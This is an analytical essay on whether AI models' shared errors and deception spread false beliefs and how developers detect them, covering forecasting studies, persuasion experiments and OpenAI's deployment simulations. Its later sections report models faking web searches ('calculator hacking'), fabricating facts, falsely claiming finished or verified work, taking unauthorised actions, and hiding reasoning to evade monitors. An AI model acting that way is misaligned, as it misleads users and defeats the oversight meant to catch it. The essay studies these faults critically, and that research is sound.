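Nearly all of these studies measured errors, not deception. A model that misjudges the number of bricks in a city is making a mistake, not giving a false answer to please the user or win a game. The sycophancy tests come closest to deception because the model's verdict changes with the person asking. We can't assume deceptive answers are as alike across users as errors are. They could be more alike if training had rewarded one convenient falsehood, such as claiming to have run a search, or less alike if the model tailored its falsehoods to each user.

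Falsehoods that reach more users also tend to be harder to identify as deception. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* treats a wrong answer that becomes right after rephrasing as evidence that the model had the right answer available. We lack that evidence for errors that survive rephrasing, which are the ones most likely to reach everybody, and many of them may come from ignorance.

To measure this directly, researchers could start with claims they can check against a record, such as the invented web search, which they can check against a search log. False claims of this kind may be rare, so comparing random conversations would be very inefficient. If one answer in 10,000 contained an invented search and these were independent, both conversations would contain one in only one of every hundred million random pairs. It would be easier to take conversations in which the model had already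 misled someone and rerun the same requests many times, with new random draws, different wordings, and different users' stored histories and apps.

We could learn most of what we want to know from two rates in these reruns. How often the model misleads again in any way measures how widely users are exposed to the same disposition, and how often it repeats the same false claim measures how widely they would share the false belief. If 60 of 100 reruns contained an invented search but only two described the same findings, the model would have a very consistent habit of inventing searches, but the findings it invented would vary widely. If only one rerun in ten thousand contained an invented search, the original would look like an isolated accident. Researchers would also need to check that the model can answer the same request honestly, to separate deception from ignorance.

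The results would be hard to interpret without a human comparison. Researchers could give the same requests to freelance assistants under similar pressure to please, and count how many falsely claim to have looked something up. People might share the habit too, since the students and working adults in the diary studies told much the same kinds of lies.

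## Whether people adopt the shared falsehood and lose their second opinion

If a model tells a thousand people the same falsehood, the harm depends on how many of them believe it and how many of those later find out that it is wrong. The share of people who end up with the false belief is roughly:

a × (1 − v × d)

Here a is the share of people who believe the model at first, v is the share of believers who check, and d is the share of checks that change the person's mind. If half of people believe the falsehood, 60% of them check it, and 90% of those checks change their minds, about 23% of people still believe it afterwards. Correlation increases the harm mainly by lowering d. If half of the sources that people check contain the same falsehood, d falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and about 37% keep the false belief.

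### Forecasts before and after ChatGPT

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro looked for signs that people outside the laboratory had adopted the errors that models share. He used data from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. The site combines their estimates into a community forecast, a median that gives recent estimates more weight.

In his first study, Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. He defined a model's error as its probability of "yes" minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, which hardly changed when he removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.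 He concludes that the three models are worth about 1.3 independent ones. But the formula for the effective number of sources gives about 1.2 for three models, and adding more such models could not raise it above 1.3.

Part of this correlation comes from the events themselves. If one forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 70%, both forecasts are too low if it happens and too high if it doesn't. So their errors are correlated even if the forecasters have never heard of each other. The correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters come from other questions, where this effect may have been weaker.

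The community forecasts were much more accurate than the models', with an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model. Anyone who had consulted a model about these questions could therefore have found a good second opinion on the site.

The second study asks whether the models had started to influence that second opinion. Spiro found 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. For each one, he took the last community forecast before November and the first one after the start of February 2023, and fitted this equation:

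shift = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − old forecast) + β₂ × (models' forecast − old forecast) + chance variation

The equation needs β₁ because people learn more about an event as it approaches, which moves their forecasts towards the truth. If the models are also roughly right, the crowd will seem to be following them. β₂ measures any movement towards the models that this learning doesn't explain.

The community forecasts shifted in the models' direction, with a correlation of 0.20, but movement towards the truth explained most of that shift. The estimate of β₂, the remaining pull towards the models' forecasts, was 0.023 (p = 0.36), which chance could easily produce. Where the models' forecast was 20 points above the community's, a pull of this size would have raised the community's forecast by about half a point.

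This is weak evidence that there was no pull. If β₂ were 0.023, a study of this size would have had only a 23% chance of detecting it. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so a pull three times as strong is still possible. Spiro estimates that about 500 questions would be enough for a reliable test. But the margin of error normally shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, and at that rate a study would need about 1,300 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a pull of 0.023.

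The timing is a bigger problem. None of the three models existed in February 2023, when ChatGPT had been available for about two months. The study therefore measures whether forecasters moved towards predictions they could not have seen. It could still detect the influence of early ChatGPT if that model's predictions leaned the same way as the later models' did, but it provides little evidence about people who have used these tools every day for years.

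In the third study, Spiro compared the models' average bias with the community's on five kinds of question. The biases below are in percentage points, and a positive bias means that forecasts of "yes" were too high.

| Topic | Models' bias | Human bias before launch | Human bias after launch | Questions resolved before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 24.9 | 25.0 | −8.1 | 16 and 8 |
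| Society | 16.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 31 and 15 |
| Health | 12.1 | −1.6 | 16.8 | 34 and 6 |
| Economics | 7.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 20 and 11 |
| Geopolitics | 7.4 | 6.8 | −6.5 | 90 and 19 |

The correlation between the human and model columns fell from 0.87 before the launch to −0.28 after it. It should have risen if people had absorbed the models' biases. Spiro suggests that the models learned existing human biases from their training data, and that forecasters may later have noticed the models' overconfidence and corrected for it.

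Five categories are too few to support much of this. The change in the correlation was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.92 in his own test). Without the technology category, the correlations would be about 0.55 before the launch and 0.41 after it, so eight technology questions account for most of the apparent reversal.

All three studies come from a preprint by a single author, and the forecasters were unusually skilled. Spiro says that people on Metaculus are among the least likely to defer to a model. When a question closes, they also find out whether they were right.

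### Experiments with slanted and flattering assistants

Experiments can ensure that people encounter a model's slant. In an early example, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant configured to argue that it is, and others used one configured to argue that it isn't. The assistant shifted people's posts toward its opinion, according to 500 independent judges, and also shifted the views on social media they gave in a survey afterwards.

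When Cheng and colleagues published their research on flattery in *Science* in 2026, they added an experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people. In two of the three experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either defended them or agreed with the Reddit users. The table shows the difference flattery made on seven-point scales.

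| Experiment | People | Increase in feeling "in the right" | Decrease in willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | 2.07 | 1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | 1.55 | 1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 1.03 | 0.49 |

The effect was smallest when people discussed a conflict from their own lives, perhaps because they knew what had happened and may already have heard the other person's side, while the other participants knew only what the researchers had told them. But the live chat also differed in other ways, so this explanation is a guess.

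Telling people that a reply came from an AI system did not detectably change how much it influenced them. Flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Both results matter for a widely used model because its users know it is a machine and may therefore consider it impartial.

Participants in these experiments had no way to find out whether they were right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much that matters. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant that the researchers had instructed to defend a particular answer. The assistant had always been right for some participants and always wrong for others.

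When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, which Jones and colleagues treat as no real difference. People trusted the assistant from the start and became more sceptical only when they saw evidence that it was wrong, which they didn't get from talking to it.

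Feedback may also give little protection against an assistant that is nearly always right. In the first experiment, 24 people had four conversations with an accurate assistant, and in the fifth it argued for a false answer. Their confidence moved 46 points towards that answer. This was about the same as the 45-point shift in the whole group with an accurate assistant, which included people who heard it defend a true answer. The test is close to the case that matters most here, a generally reliable model that repeats one falsehood. However, the group of 24 was small, the last question was the one participants had felt least sure about, and the researchers had told them not to look anything up.

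Slanted answers don't affect everyone equally, or always in the expected way. In Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues' *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), an experiment with 304 people, detailed answers given with medium confidence changed beliefs the most, and very confident ones made fewer people switch sides. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compared models with plain information on flip cards. On health topics, a model explicitly told to manipulate people reversed their beliefs more often than the cards did. A model without those instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen what people already believed.

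People can also discount a slant if they know about it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model persuaded Americans less after a message warned them that the model might reflect progressive or conservative ideas. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that warnings about flattery did not reliably change how people judged their own conflicts. Perhaps people correct more readily for a bias against their side than for one in their favour.

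### What people check, and how often

Most chatbot users say they check its answers at least sometimes. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults in May 2025, all of whom used a chatbot at least once a month. Only 39 said they never checked and only 14 said they always did. The other 947 said they checked some of the time, which could range from very rarely to almost always.

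People checking a chatbot's answers most often looked for more information online, opened the sources the chatbot gave, or read what other internet users had said about the topic. Comparing several chatbots was one of the least common checks, along with asking the chatbot how confident it was. So if people do lose their second opinion, it probably won't be because they deliberately check one model against another.

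A chatbot's own sources are an imperfect check on its answers because the model selects them. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, several of whom had encountered invented or inaccessible links. One said she might not open a link if she was in a hurry. She also took a high confidence rating to mean that the chatbot had already verified its answer, so she wouldn't need to. In a separate experiment with 5,151 people, confidence ratings and source labels had a small effect on how people saw a chatbot, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether its answer was right.

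In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. The chatbot was wrong half the time. Participants could use any source they liked, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited, so the study didn't rely on what they remembered doing.

Checking was mostly a personal habit. 82 people opened non-AI pages on all six questions, and 63 never opened one. The chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether people checked. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Only 1% of the non-AI pages people opened came from links the chatbot had supplied, although survey respondents rank such links among their usual checks.

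These habits mean that the average rate of checking can be misleading. If everyone checked half of the time, each person would eventually check a falsehood that the model kept repeating to them. If half of the people always check and the other half never do, those who never check can believe the falsehood indefinitely unless those who check tell them.

When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high if it took a friendly tone, using emojis and calling the question amazing. When Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust it, very few mentioned its warmth.

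The experiment may overstate how much people check in daily life. The researchers put a search button under every answer, paid a little extra for accuracy, and included only people willing to install tracking software. Outside an experiment, people may not feel they need to check. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people were paid for accuracy. Someone who would have admitted ignorance without the advice might then have asked somebody else.

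### When the second source shares the error

People who do check usually look for agreement between sources. Agreement was the most common reason participants gave Yazan and colleagues for settling on an answer, and it is a sensible reason if the sources are independent. To see how informative agreement is when they aren't, suppose a question has two possible answers and two sources are each wrong 10% of the time.

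If two sources are independent and each is right 90% of the time, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. When they agree, they are wrong about 1.2% of the time. If the second source is the same model giving the same answer, they always agree and the chance of error stays at 10%. If the second source is a different model that shares 60% of the first one's errors, both are wrong 6% of the time and right 86% of the time, so when they agree, they are wrong about 6.5% of the time. A user who treats this agreement as independent confirmation will think the risk of error has fallen from 10% to about 1%, when it has fallen by only about a third.

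Asking another model may help even less with contested opinions. *IssueBench* (2025) contains about 2.5 million requests for writing help on 212 political issues, based on real conversations with models. All the models it tested had very similar biases on the vast majority of these issues. If a student asks two models for an essay on AI regulation and both lean the same way, the student might reasonably but wrongly conclude that informed opinion does too.

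Yazan and colleagues are more optimistic about asking another AI tool, because participants who consulted more AI sources were more accurate. But this association was clear only when the original chatbot was right, and there was no reliable association when it was wrong. Participants who generally used more AI sources did better overall, but they did no better on the questions for which they used more than their own average. They may have been better at this kind of task, rather than helped by the extra checking.

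Opening ordinary web pages didn't predict accuracy either, probably because Yazan and colleagues deliberately used the most common misleading answer from search results. One question was which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia, but the chatbot's answer was Venezuela. Wikipedia's article on the most biodiverse countries also put Venezuela ahead of Colombia, so a conscientious person who checked it would have found the same error and become more confident.

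Models learn many of their errors from the web, so a web page that confirms a model's answer may be where the model got it. Search engines make this worse when they put a model-written summary above the results. The search button in the experiment opened results without such a summary, but anyone who searches in the usual way may read a second model's answer before reaching a page written by a person.

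Asking a person avoids some of this, though not if that person has asked the same model. Surveys that cover only whether people consult friends or experts don't measure how often this happens. If Spiro is right that models learned their biases from people, a friend who has never used a chatbot may share the error too. People might also give the friend's answer less weight than the model's. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time. However, each participant had only one kind of adviser, so the experiment doesn't show whom they would believe if the two disagreed. Some participants in *The Decision to Verify* said they preferred search results to the chatbot when several results contradicted it.

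Flattery can remove a second opinion from a conversation. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or consider their point of view. A friend of both people would probably raise that point of view without being asked.

### Reconciling the laboratory with the field

The experiments show that models can change people's beliefs, but the Metaculus data show no clear sign of this among forecasters. These findings are compatible because the experimenters made sure every participant saw the model's answer, whereas nobody knows how many Metaculus forecasters consulted a model.

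Suppose 10% of forecasters asked a model in early 2023, and each moved a third of the way from their old forecast to the model's. The average forecast would move only a thirtieth of the way, so β₂ would be about 0.033. Spiro calculates that his study could reliably detect only a pull of 0.063 or more. A median may move even less than an average when a minority changes its mind. If all forecasters had asked a model and moved a third of the way, β₂ would have been about 0.33, far above the top of the confidence interval. The study is therefore good evidence against mass deference on Metaculus in early 2023, but hardly any evidence against strong influence on a minority.

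The two kinds of study also involve different people and different subjects. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues needed feedback before they could tell good assistants from bad ones. Metaculus forecasters get that feedback, but someone who asks an AI whether he was right to shout at his brother usually gets nothing comparable. The laboratory studies are probably a better guide to his case, although they mostly measured beliefs minutes after the conversation, before someone like him could have talked to his brother.

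Some field evidence on less expert users comes from schoolwork. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned from them. It interprets the pattern as "cognitive surrender", Shaw and Nave's (2026) term for adopting a model's output as one's own answer with minimal scrutiny. If this is right, uncritical adoption is already widespread among students. But students can adopt correct answers uncritically as well as false ones, so the result bears on whether people adopt a model's answers, not on whether they end up sharing its mistakes.

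Spiro proposes a prospective study, tests on less expert forecasters, and a randomised experiment in which only some people have AI assistance. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) is a partial model for the experiment. It randomly assigned 991 people to one of three assistants and had them forecast six quantities, such as the number of commercial flights on a given day. One assistant was instructed to reason like an expert forecaster, another was instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates, and the third gave no forecasts. The researchers planned to test whether assistance makes individual forecasts more alike and thereby makes the crowd's combined forecast worse.

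That design can't isolate the effect of correlation, because everyone who received forecasting advice under the same instructions got it from the same model. A decisive experiment would also need people whose assistants differ but are wrong equally often. Suppose researchers recruit many groups of twenty people, such as classes or teams at work, and let them use an assistant for several months on questions with known answers. In some groups, all twenty assistants are wrong on the same 10% of questions. In others, each assistant is wrong on 10%, but the errors are spread out so that exactly two people get a false answer to each question. The remaining groups have no assistant.

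Members of the first two kinds of group would receive the same number of falsehoods, so any difference in their final beliefs would come from correlation. Everyone should be free to search the web, ask other models and talk to each other, and the researchers should record which sources they used and what answers they got. If people with identical assistants kept more false beliefs, and their groups made worse joint decisions, correlation would have caused the harm. If both kinds of group corrected about the same share of their false beliefs, correlation would have added little harm, at least for questions that people can check.

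The researchers would have to plant the falsehoods and tell participants about them afterwards, so the study couldn't use medical advice and probably couldn't use real quarrels. They should also plant some errors that are common on the web and some that are not. The groups with varied assistants might do little better on the common errors, because the member who looks one up could find the same wrong answer.

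## Whether one repeated fault is found and corrected sooner

People who never check a chatbot's answers won't discover a shared falsehood themselves, and those who do check may find the same error elsewhere. A developer, however, can look at many conversations at once. On the optimistic view, this makes a repeated fault easier to find and correct than scattered lies, which people must catch one at a time. People in the diary studies thought others had discovered less than a quarter of their lies.

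Suppose people make 100 million statements, and 3,000 are lies, each told by a different person. An inspector who checked a random 100,000 of the statements would find about three lies, and exposing them would leave 2,997. If the 3,000 falsehoods instead all came from one fault in one model, the inspector would still find about three, but they would all be examples of the same fault. A developer who removed that fault would also prevent every falsehood it would have produced later.

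### What a random sample can find

If a fault appears in a share p of a model's answers, the probability that a random sample of n answers contains at least one example is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives the example of a fault that affects about 3 answers in 100,000. A sample of 100,000 answers has a 95% chance of containing at least one affected answer. If the model writes a billion answers a day, the fault produces 30,000 misleading answers daily, and the sample covers less than nine seconds of output. A developer can therefore find a fault that affects a great many people by reading a tiny fraction of what the model writes.

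The example also has to be recognised, and developers mostly use graders for this, which are language models instructed to look for particular kinds of misbehaviour. If the grader detects only a third of the cases, the chance of finding the fault falls from 95% to 63%. If it can't detect the fault at all, a larger sample won't help. A grader that wrongly flags one honest answer in a thousand will also mix the three real examples with a hundred false ones, making them hard to find.

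A repeated fault can still be hard to find. Suppose a model states the wrong dose of a rare medicine to everyone who asks, but only one question in ten million is about that medicine. The errors are perfectly correlated between users, yet a random sample of 100,000 answers has only a 1% chance of including one. An investigator who suspected the fault could find it with a single question. Williams and colleagues, in their study of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting the estimated rates. This would help with rare faults only if someone has an idea of where to look.

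### Calculator hacking

One fault in the GPT-5 series is a good test of the optimistic argument. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. For example, if a man asked what share of his salary goes on rent, the model might do the division in the browser tool and then act as though it had looked something up. The answer might well be correct, but he would have a false belief about where it came from.

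Williams and colleagues call this calculator hacking and class it as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training through a shortcut instead of doing what the developers wanted. Training presumably rewarded GPT-5.1 for using the browser, even when it had nothing to search for.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. If that comparison includes GPT-5.4, the rate was above 322 per 100,000 answers, which was GPT-5.4's rate of fabricated facts. GPT-5.2 followed a month later with a calculator hacking rate of only 11.0 per 100,000, which would be a drop of at least 96% for everyone who switched to it. We can't tell from the rates alone whether OpenAI deliberately fixed the fault or another change in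 training happened to reduce it.

Finding the shared fault made it possible to track, but didn't keep it out of a later model. In March 2026, Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.4 at 35.2 per 100,000, more than three times the rate in GPT-5.2. By then OpenAI had a name for the behaviour and a grader to count it.

### Finding a fault before release

Ideally, a developer would find a fault before any user meets it. Williams and colleagues tried to do this by simulating a model's release:

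1. They take a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches these answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the known kinds.
4. The resulting rates serve as forecasts. After the release, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations and compare.

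Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to behave well only when it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labeled at least 98.9% of conversations from each group of ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including lies about tools and disallowed sexual content. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When Williams and colleagues applied the audit to simulated answers from GPT-5.1, they found calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have caught the fault before release. However, they ran this test in retrospect, and they consider it limited evidence because the behaviour was fairly common.

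The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned the same fault, calculator hacking. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, about a twentieth of the real one. That would have been an 85% fall from the rate in GPT-5.2, but the rate more than tripled. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real system, which they think better engineering could reduce. A fault in how a model uses its browser is hard to reproduce unless the simulated browser works like the real one.

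Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming every rate would stay at its GPT-5.2 level. The simulation did better than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which is where a forecast is most useful. The researchers revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before they looked at the real rates, so this wasn't entirely a test of prediction before release.

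OpenAI has since used the method on newer models. A simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model in July 2026, found no calculator hacking, according to the safety report *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026). This is encouraging, but it is also a forecast. If the simulation had covered 200,000 answers, finding no cases would suggest a real rate below about 1.5 per 100,000. If it still underestimated calculator hacking as badly as it did for GPT-5.4, the real rate could be as high as 31 per 100,000. That may be too pessimistic, since OpenAI has changed the simulation considerably. When it compared simulated results for GPT-5.5 with that model's real conversations, the median error for misaligned behaviours was a factor of 1.5.

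### How often models deceive people in real use

The same study provides figures on deception outside the laboratory. The table shows how many answers per 100,000 the graders flagged in seven categories that involve misleading the user.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hadn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
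| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

If no answer counts in more than one category, GPT-5.4 misled users in about 1.1% of its answers and GPT-5.2 in about 0.9%. Comparing these rates with those in the diary study would be unfair, because a single answer is much shorter than a ten-minute conversation and the study's participants reported their own lies.

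Calculator hacking made up only about 3% of the GPT-5.4 total. Lies about tools, which include misstating a tool's output and inventing results, increased by much more, from 65 to 207 per 100,000. The revised simulation predicted this increase almost exactly. So the method can anticipate a large increase in deception, even though it missed one in a closely related behaviour.

These rates don't cover everyone who uses OpenAI's models. Williams and colleagues studied only "Thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, and only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out:

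- temporary chats
- conversations by OpenAI employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
- the API
- Codex, OpenAI's coding tool
- conversations with file attachments.

The omissions could matter a lot. Klem and Peters found that the same company's models could be much more or less sycophantic through the API than in the app, and other kinds of deception may vary in the same way. A business that relies on a model to summarise contracts would probably use the API or attach files, so these figures wouldn't include its experience.

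The system cards for later models provide less complete evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports rates that are higher than GPT-5.4's in some categories and lower in others. Fabricated facts seemed to increase, but OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused some false alarms. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast about 10% less concealed uncertainty than in GPT-5.5 and 30% fewer false claims of finished work.

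In August 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model for people on its free and cheapest plans. The card for that update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), covers factual errors but lists no section on deception. According to the card, OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because these account for the vast majority of use. The detailed deception rates therefore come from slower models than the ones most people use.

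### A flattering model withdrawn within days

Calculator hacking persisted for months, but OpenAI reversed another shared fault in less than a week. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. Users soon posted examples of the model praising bad ideas. OpenAI started restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished about a day later.

This is close to what the optimistic argument predicts. Many people saw the same flattery at the same time, so they could compare examples and see that the model had changed. OpenAI then removed the update for everyone with one decision.

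The fault still reached the public before it was corrected. By OpenAI's account, the update had done well in its standard tests, and people who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests specifically measured sycophancy. User approval was a particularly poor check for this fault, since people tend to rate flattering answers highly.

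The speed also depended on the change being sudden and easy to see, and on OpenAI having an earlier version ready to restore. Other faults may lack these features. Calculator hacking leaves no visible sign in the conversation. Ordinary sycophancy is visible but isn't new, so restoring the previous version would not remove it.

### Who can check the developer

Only the developer can read most of the conversations, so outsiders can't verify the rates in the table. Sheahan and Carroll, who both work on the simulations at OpenAI, tested whether public conversations could be used instead. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. They had newer models write the final answer again and compared the results with rates from real use.

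GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on the public WildChat conversations at a rate similar to that in real use, although people had written the messages more than a year before the model existed. Across all categories and three models, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data.

However, outsiders would have more trouble measuring deception. Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors in six categories related to tools and longer tasks, which include every behaviour in the table except claims of real-world experiences. An outside auditor could notice that a fault like calculator hacking exists and still badly misjudge how common it is.

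OpenAI's models also grade OpenAI's models. In a separate comparison of 15 models from four companies, Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that their judge, an OpenAI model, may have favoured other OpenAI models. The ranking barely changed when they replaced the judge with another OpenAI model, but that model could share the same bias. More reassuringly, the ranking closely matched one from Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic developed, for the 11 models that appeared in both.

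The choice of grader matters more for some faults than for others. If a model claims to have run a search that it didn't, the grader can compare the answer with a record of what the browser did, and any competent grader should reach the same verdict. But if a model has learned a false treaty date, a grader from the same company may have learned it too. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer were somewhat more likely to share wrong answers. The checks could therefore catch a more obvious lie but miss a sincere misconception, which would then reach everyone who asks.

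### Faults that graders don't expect

A grader may also underrate a kind of misbehaviour that its instructions don't mention. OpenAI checked this for GPT-5.5 with a monitor that watches its staff's coding tools and rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The researchers removed each known category from the monitor's instructions and tested it on examples from that category. Of the cases previously rated 3, the monitor still rated 95% at 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half at 3.

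Human reviewers mainly looked at cases rated 3 or 4. So the monitor would have detected a problem in nearly all of the test cases, but nobody would have followed up on most of them. OpenAI was developing extra checks to flag unusual lower-rated cases for people. The test covered coding agents, and a grader of ordinary conversations might do better or worse.

Some categories can't be measured from the answer alone. Graders count a fabricated fact only if the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) indicates that something it presents as true isn't. If a later model stopped writing down its doubts, the measured rate of fabrication would fall even if users received the same false answers.

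OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to. The card also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. That probably reflects some real improvement, since Astra also did better at staying within its authorised limits in other tests, but fewer flags are weaker evidence of honesty when the model's chain of thought reveals less.

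A fault that disappears when someone looks for it would be a bigger problem for the optimistic argument, which depends on three examples in a sample representing thousands elsewhere. If a model misled people mainly where it predicted that nobody would check, a developer could examine a very large sample and still underestimate the fault. Astra evaded monitoring largely in tests where researchers had told it to, so the results show that it has some ability to hide misbehaviour but don't show that it does so in ordinary use. OpenAI has nevertheless extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, including public use.

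### After the developer finds the fault

Fixing a fault in a model doesn't correct the false beliefs the fault has already created. A carmaker that discovers faulty brakes can write to the owners. Williams and colleagues work with conversations from which OpenAI has removed names and account details, and they publish only overall rates. This protects people's privacy, but a researcher who finds a false answer can't simply contact the person who received it. The published method doesn't include telling users, and it isn't clear how often developers do so by other means.

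When a developer releases a better model, the correction may never reach people the old one misled, because they have no reason to ask the same question again. This hardly matters for calculator hacking if the calculation was right. It matters much more if the model gave someone the wrong dose or encouraged him to leave his job. If a person had lied to him instead, he might at least see her again, and she could confess or give herself away.

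A new model can also bring new faults. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking in simulation, but in OpenAI's internal coding work it took serious unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.5, though the rate remained low. In one case, it changed a research draft to claim that it had computed and verified an equation when it hadn't. When challenged, it found that the program had just inserted the expected result. OpenAI suspects that the model's greater persistence partly explains the increase in unauthorised actions, so training that makes a model more useful may also make it more likely to mislead.

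Williams and colleagues found that the rate for the typical category varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next. Changes to OpenAI's instructions to its models, or to what users ask about, may explain some of this variation. A low rate in the week after a repair could therefore be temporary, so the developer would have to keep measuring the fault in later weeks and later models to know that it had gone.
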